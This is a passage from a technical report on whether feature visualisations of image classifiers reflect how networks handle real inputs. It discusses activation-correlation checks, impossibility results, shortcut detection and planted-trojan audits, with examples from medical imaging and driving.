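If the team wants to explain only one output, such as the pneumonia logit, it can use 84 different X-rays in place of 84 units, but the result would then apply only to that logit. If the gain appears only for the strongly activating X-rays, radiologists should not use the feature visualisations to predict how the classifier will score an ordinary patient.

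## Whether the images reflect how the network handles real inputs

Researchers can also test a synthetic picture without human judges by running it through the network and comparing the activations with those that real images produce. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues did this for one method on one older network. In most of the network, the activations for the synthetic pictures were no more similar to those for photographs of the same class than to those for photographs of other classes. They also proved that no method that shows only a unit's strongest and weakest inputs can guarantee correct predictions about its other inputs.

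### Comparing activations layer by layer

If a synthetic picture gets a high "cat" logit because it contains eyes, ears and fur, the middle-layer neurons that respond to these parts in photographs of cats should also respond to the picture. If they stay inactive and other neurons raise the logit instead, the picture is a poor guide to how the network recognises real cats.

Geirhos and colleagues tested this on GoogLeNet in four steps:

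1. They picked ten of the network's 1,000 classes at random and made ten visualisations of each class logit, using the method of Olah and colleagues.
2. They ran the visualisations and a set of real photographs through the network and recorded the activations at its 138 layers and sub-layers. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.
3. At each layer, they compared three kinds of pairs: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a visualisation with a photograph of its own class.
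4. They averaged the results for each kind of pair.

The researchers used only ten classes and a sample of the possible pairs because they estimated that just comparing photographs of different classes would take about 1,800 years for the full set.

To compare two images, they used Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the neurons in a layer from most to least active for each image and measures how well the rankings agree:

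ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of neurons and d is the difference between a neuron's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0 and opposite ones give −1. The example below uses an invented layer of five neurons.

| Neuron | Cat photo | Second cat photo | Aeroplane photo | "Cat" visualisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 50 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
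| 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Correlation with first cat photo | | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The visualisation produces much higher activations than the photographs, but this does not affect its correlation, because only the order of the neurons counts.

The researchers then put the results on a scale where 1 is the average for two photographs of the same class and 0 is the average for two photographs of different classes:

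score = (v − b) / (s − b)

Here v is the average correlation between visualisations and photographs of their own class, s is the average between photographs of the same class, and b is the average between photographs of different classes. In the example, the score is (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.14, so the visualisation resembles cat photographs only slightly more than an aeroplane photograph does.

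In roughly the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers, the real scores were close to 0, but they rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

The rise near the output is partly inevitable. GoogLeNet computes the "cat" logit as a weighted sum of the activations just before it, so any picture with a very high "cat" logit must produce activations that fit those weights. The middle layers are a better test. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a useful picture may differ from photographs in its simplest features, such as edges. But Olah and colleagues had described some of the later layers as detecting parts of objects, and a picture that explains how the network recognises cats should activate those layers in much the same way as cat photographs do.

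### What passing or failing means

Visualisations look unlike anything in the network's training data, which might be enough to explain the low scores. To test this, the researchers calculated new baselines from two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as the training data but is harder, and typical networks are 10–15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects that belong to none of the network's classes. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same class from either collection still produced more similar activations than a visualisation and a photograph of its class did.

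Unfamiliar objects therefore don't explain the result. But both collections consist of photographs, with ordinary lighting, texture and perspective. Line drawings would be a more demanding comparison, because they differ from photographs in style but people can still recognise what they show.

A low score can also have a harmless cause. Photographs of cats usually show a whole cat and often a sofa, so they activate neurons for legs and cushions as well as eyes. If the "cat" logit depended mainly on eyes, a picture of only eyes would explain it well but still score below 1. Supporters of feature visualisation see such omissions as an advantage. But omission alone is unlikely to explain a score near 0, because a picture of cats' eyes should still resemble a cat photograph more than an aeroplane photograph in the layers that detect eyes.

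An engineer could distinguish between the two explanations by multiplying each activation by an estimate of its effect on the logit before ranking the neurons. Neurons for sofas would then get little weight. If the score stayed near 0, the picture would probably be raising the logit through features that matter little in real photographs.

A picture meant to explain how the network handles whole images of a class must pass the check. If it activates quite different neurons from real images of that class, it raises the logit in some other way. But passing is not enough. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. Suppose a unit responds only to the grass, and its visualisation shows realistic cows in a field. The picture would pass, because real photographs of cows contain the same things, but most readers would wrongly conclude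 that the unit detects cows.

The check also compares only which neurons are active, so it cannot show which ones cause the output. Two images can activate the same hundred neurons while a different ten of them raise the logit for each image. The paper describes its result as a difference in the "paths" that images take through the network, but correlations alone cannot identify those paths.

The pathologists who labelled Gustav and colleagues' synthetic tissue images judged only how readable the images were, so their answers can't replace a check of whether the images reflect how the network handles real inputs. Anyone with such images and a collection of labelled patches can run that check.

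### Pictures that start from real photographs

*Don't trust your eyes* recommends that anyone who proposes a new visualisation method should run this check on it. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) did so for a method that starts from a real photograph instead of noise. Its program maximises

a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where x₀ is the photograph, a(x) is the unit's activation and h(x) is the list of activations at a chosen layer, usually an early one. The second term is a penalty that grows as the network's response to the altered image moves away from its response to the original. At each step, the program applies the same random crops and noise to both images, so that it compares like with like.

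Ordinary visualisations again did poorly on the check, but the altered photographs did very well. Their activations correlated more strongly with those of real photographs of the class than the real photographs' activations did with one another, and the researchers called these images "supernatural". Removing the penalty made the activations drift towards those of ordinary visualisations, while too strong a penalty left the image almost unchanged and lowered its score in the later layers.

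This result shows that a picture can strongly activate a unit and still produce natural activations inside the network. It is weaker evidence that the picture is a good explanation, because the program started with a photograph and the penalty favoured similar activations.

One of the paper's examples shows how such a picture can mislead. The researchers altered a photograph of an iguana to raise the logit for "school bus", one of the classes that the photograph suppressed most. Features of a school bus appeared in the image, although the network had not detected anything bus-like in the iguana. The researchers therefore recommend combining the method with an attribution map, so that the finished picture shows changes only where the original photograph already contributed to the logit.

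The paper also tests whether the method helps people, using a two-photograph task limited to cases where the unit was responding to something unlike its usual top images. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with the new pictures, 55.9% with dataset examples and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports a statistically significant advantage for its method, but the lead over dataset examples is only half the standard error of either score, so the practical benefit is uncertain.

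In 2025, Görgün and colleagues made a related comparison for VITAL, at a single layer near the output. They plotted the activations for five dog breeds in two dimensions. VITAL's pictures lay in the middle of the photographs of the right breed, while pictures from the Fourier method all fell at one point far from any photograph. Pictures from DeepInversion also lay among the right photographs, but the researchers found it hard to recognise a dog in them, so a picture can produce natural activations without being readable.

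VITAL is designed to match activations, so a high score on the layers it matched shows little more than that the optimisation worked. But for ResNet-50, Görgün and colleagues found that matching only the outputs of the first and last blocks was enough to produce high-quality images. An engineer could do the same and run the check on the layers in between, where a high score would be evidence that the images reflect how the network handles real inputs.

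### What the highest and lowest points reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether better optimisation could ever make feature visualisation fully reliable. To find out, they assumed a perfect version of the method. Let f(x) be a unit's activation for an image x, with both the pixels and the activation scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The perfect method returns four things:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

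The reader has the image with the lowest activation, the image with the highest, and both activation values. The reader then uses some rule D to predict the activation for every other image. D could be a radiologist's judgement or a computer program, because the proof does not depend on how D works.

A reader can always guess the value halfway between f_min and f_max. This guess is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem states that no rule can guarantee anything better. For any rule D and any unit f, there is another unit f′ with exactly the same Φ for which

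max |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2

where D(x) is the prediction for image x and the maximum is over all possible images. This remains true if the reader knows that the unit belongs to a neural network. It also remains true if the reader knows that the unit is monotonic, which means that brightening pixels never lowers its activation, or that darkening them never does.

Feature visualisation can produce the same image for two classifiers that respond very differently to real inputs. Suppose x is the amount of haze in an X-ray, from 0 for a clear lung to 1 for a completely white one. One classifier computes f(x) = x and another computes g(x) = x¹⁰. Both outputs are highest at x = 1, so maximising either one gives a completely white lung. At x = 0.5, however, the first classifier outputs 0.5 and the second outputs about 0.001.

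| Haze x | f(x) = x | g(x) = x¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.0001 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both classifiers give the same lowest output for a clear lung and the same highest output for a white one, so their visualisations are identical. But for a patient with a haze of 0.8, the first gives 0.80 and the second gives 0.11. A radiologist who saw only the visualisations could not tell whether this patient's score would be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

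The proof uses two functions that differ even more. The first stays at the minimum until halfway between x_min and x_max and then rises to the maximum. The second reaches the maximum by the halfway point and stays there. Assuming that the activation covers the full range from 0 to 1, the first function is 0 at the halfway point and the second is 1. The reader has the same information about both, so must make the same prediction for both. A prediction of 0.3 would be wrong by 0.3 for the first function and by 0.7 for the second, and any prediction would be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

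More knowledge about the function helps only when it is very restrictive.

| What the reader knows about the unit | What the four values guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is a neural network or monotonic | Nothing better than the halfway guess |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | Errors of at least a quarter of the range remain possible |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate | Useful predictions only if the rate is low |
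| It is a straight-line function of two or more variables | Full prediction in some cases but not in all |
| It is a straight-line function of one variable | Exact prediction everywhere |

Both f and g are convex, since neither curve rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. Knowing that a unit is convex would therefore not help the radiologist tell f from g.

If we knew that the unit's output was a straight-line function of one variable, two points would be enough to determine it, because only one straight line passes through both. If the output is 0.1 with no haze and 0.9 with full haze, the slope is (0.9 − 0.1) / (1 − 0) = 0.8, and the function must be 0.1 + 0.8x. A haze of 0.8 then gives 0.74. Knowing that the function was a straight line would also rule out x¹⁰ in the earlier example.

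Two pixels are enough to make prediction uncertain again. Let x₁ and x₂ be the brightness of the left and right pixels, and take these two units:

- u = 0.1 + 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂
- w = 0.9 + 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂

Units u and w both reach their maximum of 1 when the left pixel is white and the right one is black, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are swapped. For two white pixels, u is 0.9 and w is 0.1. Unit u depends mostly on the left pixel and w mostly on the right, but their perfect visualisations are the same.

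Geirhos and colleagues note that a regulariser can sometimes restore the missing information. Suppose the program measures brightness from mid-grey, so that black is −0.5 and white is 0.5, and subtracts the sum of the squared pixel values from the activation. The result is highest when each pixel equals half its weight. The picture for u is then (0.45, −0.05), with a bright left pixel and a right one close to grey, while the picture for w is (0.05, −0.45). The reader can see which pixel matters more. This works because the units are linear. In a deep network, the effect of each pixel depends on the others, so the picture does not reveal a fixed set of weights.

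The limit on how fast a unit can change is also very strict. If the activation covers the full range and the two extreme images are as different as possible, the impossibility result applies to any unit whose activation could change at a rate of 2 or more per full range of pixel brightness. Static that shifted every pixel by 1% could raise the invented pneumonia classifier's probability from 12% to 95%, a rate of at least 0.83 / 0.01 = 83. Training that makes a network less sensitive to such static lowers this rate, but the rate would have to fall from at least 83 to below 2 before the theorem offered any reassurance.

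### Whether this matters for trained networks

The theorem concerns a reader's largest error over every possible image, most of which look like static. A radiologist only needs predictions for X-rays and might be satisfied with being right in most cases. The theorem therefore sets a much higher standard than many people have in mind when they ask for an explanation. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that "understand" has no agreed definition and that theirs will not suit everyone.

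A visualisation also supports some claims that don't depend on predicting the network's response to other images. If a picture of hazy lungs gives a pneumonia logit of 11, the classifier responds strongly to at least one image with haze in it, though the picture cannot establish how much ordinary haze raises the logit in a patient's image. A high-scoring picture that plainly contains no medical cue can disprove a supplier's claim that only images with such a cue can score highly.

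Participants in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues chose the right photograph 82% of the time with synthetic pictures, which seems to contradict the theorem. Geirhos and colleagues reply that a person's way of reading pictures can happen to suit a particular unit. For every such unit, there is another possible unit that has the same visualisation but for which that way of reading fails, and the person cannot know in advance which one they are looking at.

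This reply is correct about possible units, but a network contains only the units that training produced. People did better than chance on average across dozens of channels, so training seems to produce units that fit people's interpretations more often than the theorem requires. The choice task was also easier than the one in the theorem, because the test photographs came from the two ends of the unit's activation range. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme photographs, scores with synthetic pictures fell nearly to chance.

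The theorem has a version for trained networks, but it allows any training data. Geirhos and colleagues prove it by constructing data for which the misleading function is the best possible fit. Training on real X-rays might rarely produce such functions. They leave this question open, but note that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off each channel of ResNet-50 in turn, by setting its activation to zero, and measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and error on each test photograph. They then calculated how much of a channel's total effect came from the photographs that activated it most.

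| Photographs, ranked by activation | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 photographs) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 photographs) | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The photographs that activate a channel most strongly matter more than average ones, but there are so few of them that nearly all of the channel's effect comes from other photographs. Adding up the effects may exaggerate the importance of weaker activations, because the total includes many small changes that would not alter a decision. Even so, someone who looks only at the strongest activations will miss most of what the channel does.

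Activation maximisation looks for images that activate a channel as strongly as possible, so it can mislead when weaker activations have a different cause. For some channels, the cause is roughly the same at all levels. One channel responded to birds throughout its range, although to different kinds of birds at different levels. Another responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. An engineer relying on activation maximisation could easily name this channel "snow" and miss its response to dog-like animals.

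Some real units may be easier to understand because they behave more linearly. Geirhos and colleagues examined 84 units in GoogLeNet for which they had human scores. They ran activation maximisation from photographs that strongly activated each unit and measured the angle by which the gradient changed direction. Units with smaller angles over the first steps were easier for people to predict (the correlation between angle and score was −0.36). A second measure, how far the whole run strayed from a straight line, was essentially uncorrelated with the scores (0.02). The researchers call this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that networks designed to be more linear might have more reliable visualisations.

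### Dataset examples and larger samples

Dataset examples pass the layer-by-layer check automatically because they are real images, but the theory still applies to them. Two functions can have the same ten strongest images, with the same activations, and differ on the eleventh. This can also happen in practice, as with the channel that responds to snow and dogs, whose top photographs would all show winter sports.

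Making several different visualisations has the same limitation. If all of them come from near the top of the unit's activation range, they give little information about the middle of that range. An engineer who wants to know how a unit behaves on ordinary images has to include some in the analysis.

Oikarinen and Weng fit each channel's activations over their whole range with a weighted sum of concepts. Their description of the snow channel begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. A second program then estimates how likely each concept is to be present in new photographs and uses the weights to predict the activations. This directly tests whether the description predicts the channel's response to new images, which a visualisation cannot guarantee under the theorem. However, the test depends on a list of concepts and on a model that can recognise them, and such a model might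 not recognise subtle signs of disease.

The sampling method of Zhou and colleagues could in principle recover the whole function. It makes images more common the more strongly they activate a unit, according to q(x) = p(x) · exp(β s(x)) / Z. Rearranging this gives

s(x) = [log(q(x) / p(x)) + log Z] / β

so anyone who knew both distributions exactly could work out the activation for every natural image, up to a constant. In the earlier example with β = 1, zebras rose from 1% of natural photographs to 36% of the samples, while everything else fell from 99% to 64%. Zebras became about 36 times as common, and other images 0.65 times as common. The ratio between these numbers is about 55, and its natural logarithm is 4, which is exactly the difference in activation.

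This calculation needs the overall frequencies. A reader would learn from a page of ten samples that the unit responds to zebras, but not how it responds to a faintly striped shirt, which might appear once in thousands of samples.

In a simulation with an invented two-dimensional distribution, Zhou and colleagues compared their approach with keeping only images above a threshold, setting both to the same average activation. Their samples stayed closer to the original distribution, with a difference of 0.51 compared with 0.62 at the highest setting, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The samples also changed less when the target moved slightly. This supports using samples instead of a hard cut-off, but the advantage in real medical images is unknown.

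### A scanner or camera that never produces such images

The synthetic pictures in these experiments are easy to tell apart from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to do this, using pictures from different stages of the optimisation, and it classified 99.5% of new images correctly. A hospital scanner or a car's camera is therefore very unlikely to produce anything like the synthetic pictures.

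An invented pedestrian detector shows what can go wrong. Let s measure how clearly an image shows a human outline and c measure the contrast of any stripes, both from 0 to 1. The detector's logit is

4s + 20 × max(0, c − 0.5)

so stripes have no effect until their contrast exceeds 0.5. The car's camera never records stripes with a contrast above 0.4, which means that only the outline matters on the road. But the highest possible logit is 14, and 10 of it comes from stripes. An engineer who maximised this logit would get a picture full of stripes and might spend weeks investigating pedestrian crossings.

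The picture would become relevant if the manufacturer fitted a new camera that recorded contrasts up to 0.7. Stripes could then add 4 to the logit, as much as a perfect human outline. A visualisation can reveal a response that is harmless with one sensor but dangerous with another. It can't show which case applies, so the engineer needs to know the range of images the sensor produces and should measure it again after changing the equipment or image processing.

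The engineer can see how a feature works within that range by adding it to real images in small steps. For the two haze classifiers, the engineer would take X-rays of clear lungs, add realistic haze from none up to the most seen in patients, and record the output at each step. The resulting curves would show which classifier computes x and which computes x¹⁰. If haze in patients never exceeded 0.6, the second classifier would hardly respond to it, even though its visualisation showed only haze.

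The layer-by-layer check also needs adjustment for medical scans. Chest X-rays have much the same layout, so two scans from different classes may produce almost the same activations as two from the same class. If the average correlation is 0.91 for scans from different classes and 0.92 for scans from the same class, a visualisation that has a correlation of 0.40 with scans of its class would score (0.40 − 0.91) / (0.92 − 0.91) = −51. This score is hard to interpret and would change greatly if either average moved by 0.005. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where the two averages differed by less than 0.01, but doing so for scans might exclude much of the network from the check.

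An engineer can reduce the problem by first subtracting each neuron's average activation over many scans. This removes most of what all chests have in common, so the correlations depend on how each image differs from a typical one. The engineer should also report the raw correlations next to the scores. If the "pneumonia" picture still resembles healthy chests as much as chests with pneumonia, radiologists have no good reason to treat it as a picture of what the classifier detects in their patients.

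## Whether the method finds shortcuts and faults

People often use feature visualisation to check whether a model relies on the wrong cue. A picture can help even if it is a poor guide to how the network handles typical images, because one recognisable hint is enough to prompt a test. Researchers have found suspicious cues this way. But when a team planted known faults in a network trained on photographs, people who saw the better kind of class visualisation picked the right fault from eight options only 37% of the time. Guessing would have given 12.5%.

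### Hands, fences and watermarks

Carloni visualised classes of Inception-V3, a network trained on everyday photographs. The pictures for "hammer", "nail", "screw" and "knot" contained fingers, hands and arms, which often appear in photographs of people using these things. The picture for "plate" contained forks, knives and glasses. The pictures for "llama" and "zebra" contained fences, which are common in zoo photographs.

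Hands and fences are plausible shortcuts, but the pictures don't show how much the network depends on them. A network can respond to hands and still recognise a hammer lying on a bench. Someone could test this dependence by covering the hand in photographs of hammers, or by showing the network a hand holding a spoon. Carloni reports no such test and accepts that these pictures cannot prove what a unit has learned. The examples are also hand-picked, so they don't show how many shortcuts the method missed.

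A layer can have a thousand units or more, too many for most teams to inspect one by one. Bykov and colleagues designed DORA to search for the units that respond to something out of place. The program makes a few synthetic pictures for each unit in a layer, then records how strongly those pictures activate every unit in the layer. Each unit therefore gets a list of average activations, and units that detect similar things should have similar lists. The program measures the distance between two lists from the angle θ between them:

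d = √((1 − cos θ) / 2)

Suppose a layer has three units that detect dogs, wolves and printed text, and their lists are (9, 7, 1), (8, 9, 1) and (0, 1, 8). The dog unit is at a distance of 0.09 from the wolf unit and 0.65 from the text unit. An outlier-detection program then flags the units that lie far from the rest.

In ResNet18, a small photograph network, this search flagged about 1% of the 512 units in the layer before the logits. The synthetic pictures for one of them contained patterns like Chinese characters. Some of the network's training photographs carry watermarks, though none of its classes is a watermark. The researchers tested the unit by adding random Chinese characters to copies of ordinary images. In a random pair of one original and one altered image, the altered image would activate the unit more 94% of the time. Because the two sets differed only in the characters, this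 is good evidence that the unit detects them.

The researchers found a detector of Latin letters in DenseNet121, the network design used for CheXNet. The detector scored 84% on a similar test, and still scored 81% after they retrained the whole network on chest X-rays. A medical classifier can therefore keep a text detector it learned from photographs, which could make it easier to learn a shortcut from a scanner's printed markings. The researchers did not report whether adding text changed the retrained network's diagnoses.

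DORA has both misses and false alarms. The Latin-letter unit appeared only after the researchers widened the search from the most unusual 1% of units to 3.5%. In CLIP, the most unusual unit detected white backgrounds, and several others seemed to detect rare but legitimate things. The search also depends on the unwanted behaviour being rare. If almost every X-ray in the training data carried printed text, many units might respond to it and none would stand out.

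Synthetic pictures can reveal a feature that is missing from the available images. For another unit in CLIP, the synthetic picture showed a *Star Wars* theme, but the photographs in a standard collection that most activated the unit did not, because the collection had no *Star Wars* images. CLIP's own training data is not public. A hospital that buys a classifier may have the same problem, since its X-rays may lack a marking that was common in the supplier's data.

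### Planted faults

To measure how often such pictures reveal a fault, researchers need a network whose faults they already know. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 photograph classifier. Each was a *trojan*, a link between a trigger and a wrong answer, which the network learned from a small number of altered or relabelled training images.

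Four of the triggers were small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley face that changed the network's answer to "bullfrog". Another four were styles applied to the whole image, such as wood grain. The rest were objects already in the photograph, such as a fork, which the network learned to label "cicada". The pasted pictures and styles worked on at least 82% of test images, and the objects on 31–43%.

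The researchers used nine tools to make pictures for each fault. For each tool, 100 people saw its ten best pictures per fault and chose the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine tools.

| Pictures shown | Pasted picture | Style | Object | All 12 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class logit, Fourier method | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Class logit, CPPN method | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
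| Inner neurons, Fourier method | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Inner neurons, CPPN method | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| TABOR, a trojan detector | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Patch made from pixels | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Patch from a generator's altered code | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Patch from a retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| Patch chosen from real photographs | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
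| All nine tools | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The first four rows are ordinary feature visualisations. In the CPPN method, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position, and the program adjusts that network's weights instead of the pixels. Both class-logit methods maximised the same logits, but one did no better than guessing and the other did three times as well. Even the better method was erratic, as 97% of people identified the smiley face but only 1% identified a strawberry.

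Pictures of inner neurons did worse than pictures of the class logit, although the researchers chose the neurons that most influenced that logit. They suggest that a trigger usually activates many neurons together, and that pictures of single neurons add irrelevant detail.

The patch tools instead search for a small patch that changes the network's output when pasted into real photographs. This is closer to how a trigger works, which may explain why three of the four patch tools did better than any ordinary feature visualisation.

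Casper and colleagues also tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained the pasted trigger, which gave these methods an advantage. They measured how well each heat map matched the trigger's true position. Their baseline was an edge detector, a simple program that outlines whatever is in an image without using the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. The researchers conclude that synthetic pictures achieve more with less information. That seems fair, but the tests used different measures, so they don't show how often people would have found the triggers with heat maps.

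The success rates may overstate how often people would find real faults. An engineer with a new model has no list of eight options, and networks tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly. But experts may do better than the public. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up in which entrants also had to name four secret triggers, all everyday objects, without a list. Using a feature visualisation method with weak regularisers, Tagade and Rumbelow correctly named the spoon, the carrot and the chair, but mistook the fourth trigger, a potted plant, for a Christmas tree.

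Two other entries identified all four. One of them, Nicolson's TextCAVs, uses words instead of pictures. It ranks them by how strongly a class responds to the concept each one describes, then looks for words that draw a stronger response from the suspect network than from a clean one. A hospital will rarely have a clean version of its classifier for comparison.

In the competition, an improved patch generator also set a new record on the original 12 faults, but the style triggers remained hard to find. Neither the nine original tools nor the featured entries included MACO or VITAL, so these results don't show whether newer visualisations would reveal more.

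### Cues that nobody suspects

The people in these tests knew that the network had a fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied users who did not know about a fault. They tested attribution maps, rankings of influential training images, and concept scores, which measure how strongly an output responds to a concept that the user names. They did not test feature visualisation.

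The researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. Attribution maps and concept scores could reveal the tag if the user suspected it and tested for it. The maps gave little sign of a problem when the image had no tag, and when it had one, they often highlighted it even in networks that did not rely on it.

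In one study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among participants who had not been warned about possible false cues, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three types of explanation tested. Among those who had been warned, only the concept scores lowered the median to 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to the study, proposes another way to compare explanations and argues that some types may reveal unknown cues after all.

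Feature visualisation avoids one of these obstacles because it can draw a tag that is missing from the user's images. Denain and Steinhardt (2022) provide more direct evidence in *Auditing Visualizations*, using *caricatures*, a type of feature visualisation that exaggerates what one layer represents in a given image. They made caricatures of the same 50 photographs for 12 normal networks and 24 abnormal ones. A program then measured whether the abnormal network's caricatures differed more from the normal networks' caricatures than those differed from one another.

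The caricatures revealed the fault in all six networks with planted triggers, but in only one of the four trained on photographs with the class number printed in the corner, a cue much like a scanner marking. They revealed it in none of the three networks trained without examples of a particular class. Integrated Gradients, an attribution method, revealed the fault in all four networks with the printed number but in only one of the six with triggers, so neither method could replace the other.

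Denain and Steinhardt designed this test to be easy, so the failures are more informative than the successes. But a caricature depends on the photograph it starts from. These photographs did not contain the printed number, though a class visualisation might have shown it.

### How a scanner marking stays hidden

In the invented pneumonia classifier, the word "PORTABLE" adds 4 to the logit and the haze in real lungs adds at most 1. A regulariser can erase the word from a visualisation, but the word can also be missing when no regulariser is used. Suppose that each region of a synthetic picture has room for one pattern, and that exaggerated haze adds 5 to the logit while the word adds 4. The program then fills every region with haze, although in real X-rays the word adds at least four times as much to the logit as haze does.

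Tagade and Rumbelow had this problem in the competition, where maximising the logit tended to hide the planted triggers behind stronger features of the class. A different objective only partly solved it. The record-setting entry dealt with it by penalising patches that looked like the target class. An engineer could similarly search for a small patch that raises the pneumonia logit on clear chests but doesn't look like diseased lung.

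Some cues are too faint to recognise. If the mobile machine printed nothing on its images but made them slightly grainier, the visualisation might contain only a fine grain, which people would take for noise and most regularisers would remove. Adebayo and colleagues cite a real network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. The style triggers are the planted faults most like this, and no tool reliably revealed them.

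The viewer may also fail to recognise a cue that the visualisation shows. The word "PORTABLE" might appear as a few broken strokes, which a radiologist who has never thought about the text the machine prints on images could mistake for an artefact. Viewers may also have missed cues in the abstract pictures from Carloni's chest X-ray sex classifier.

### Checks that need no picture

A hospital can often find such a fault more easily by counting errors for each group of patients. In the invented test below, the classifier outputs "pneumonia" whenever it assigns pneumonia a probability above 50%.

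| X-ray machine | Patients | With pneumonia | Classifier's answer | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 800 | 40 | "No pneumonia" for everyone | 40 missed cases |
| Mobile, prints "PORTABLE" | 200 | 160 | "Pneumonia" for everyone | 40 false alarms |

The classifier is right for 920 of the 1,000 patients, but it has diagnosed pneumonia in everyone X-rayed on the mobile machine and in nobody X-rayed on the fixed one. The hospital can discover this only if it records which machine took each X-ray and compares the results by machine.

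Testing at another hospital can reveal a shortcut even if nobody suspects the machine. If the second hospital had the same mix of patients but its mobile machines printed nothing, the classifier would miss all 200 cases of pneumonia and its accuracy would fall to 80%. The drop alone would not identify the cause, though, and accuracy would not drop if both hospitals used the same machines. Similarly, a vehicle team can test in another city and compare error rates between day and night, or between pedestrians on and off marked crossings.

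Once somebody suspects a cue, adding it to real images or removing it gives the clearest answer. Adebayo and colleagues add the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes and calculate a *spurious score*:

score = images that switch to the cue's class / all images tested

A network counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1. Adding "PORTABLE" to X-rays of clear lungs raises the invented classifier's logit from −2 to 2, so every answer switches and the score is 1. If the word raised the logit by only 1.5, no answer would switch and the score would be 0, even though the predicted probability would rise from 12% to 38%. An engineer should therefore also record the change in the logit.

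### From a picture to a test

Adding and removing cues tests only the cues that somebody has thought of, but visualisations can suggest new ones. Rupprecht and colleagues, for example, tested their driving agent with careless pedestrians because of what they saw in its visualisations. A hospital or vehicle team could proceed as follows.

1. Compare error rates between machines, sites and groups of patients or road users. These results may already point to a fault.
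2. Make several visualisations of the class logit with different starting images and at least two methods, and add a patch search. People who saw the pictures from all nine tools did slightly better than those who saw the pictures from the best one, although the difference could have been chance.
3. Ask several people to write down, independently, anything that doesn't belong. For X-rays, they should include someone who knows the machines and their markings, such as a radiographer.
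4. Turn each suspicion into a prediction that could be wrong. For example, "PORTABLE" will raise the pneumonia logit by at least 1 when added to X-rays from the fixed machine, but random letters of the same size will not.
5. Test the prediction on real images that the model was not trained on. Add the word to some X-rays and cover it with matching background in others. Make the same edits with random letters and in another corner, to check that the editing itself has no effect.
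6. Count how many decisions change and how often the cue occurs in practice. A marking that appears on one X-ray in five is more urgent than one that appears on one in 10,000.
7. After retraining the model, repeat the test on real images. A new visualisation without the word would not show that the fault has gone.

If random letters raise the logit as much as "PORTABLE" does, the classifier responds to printed text in general, not just to that word. The team should then also test other markings, such as side letters and hospital names.

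Finding nothing in the visualisations should change the team's opinion very little. People who saw the better class visualisations were right 37% of the time, which corresponds to recognising about 28% of the faults and guessing the rest. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that a classifier relies on a shortcut, and that the pictures reveal 28% of shortcuts and never give a false alarm. If they show nothing suspicious, the chance falls only to

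0.2 × 0.72 / (0.2 × 0.72 + 0.8) = 15%

The 28% comes from a network trained on photographs, and the rate for a medical or driving model could be different. A supplier can estimate the rate for its own model by adding artificial markings to copies of its training data, retraining the model on each copy, and asking reviewers who don't know about the markings to look for faults. If they find three of ten markings, the supplier can use 30% as a rough detection rate in this calculation.

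## What clinicians, engineers and regulators can rest on a visualisation

No published trial appears to have shown feature visualisations to clinicians while they were diagnosing patients. The closest evidence comes from studies of other explanations, mostly heat maps. These explanations usually added little benefit beyond that of the AI's answer alone. Engineers have more use for visualisations because they can follow up a suspicious picture with a test. The main rules on medical AI and automated driving require transparency or a safety argument, but not feature visualisation.

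### No trials of the method itself

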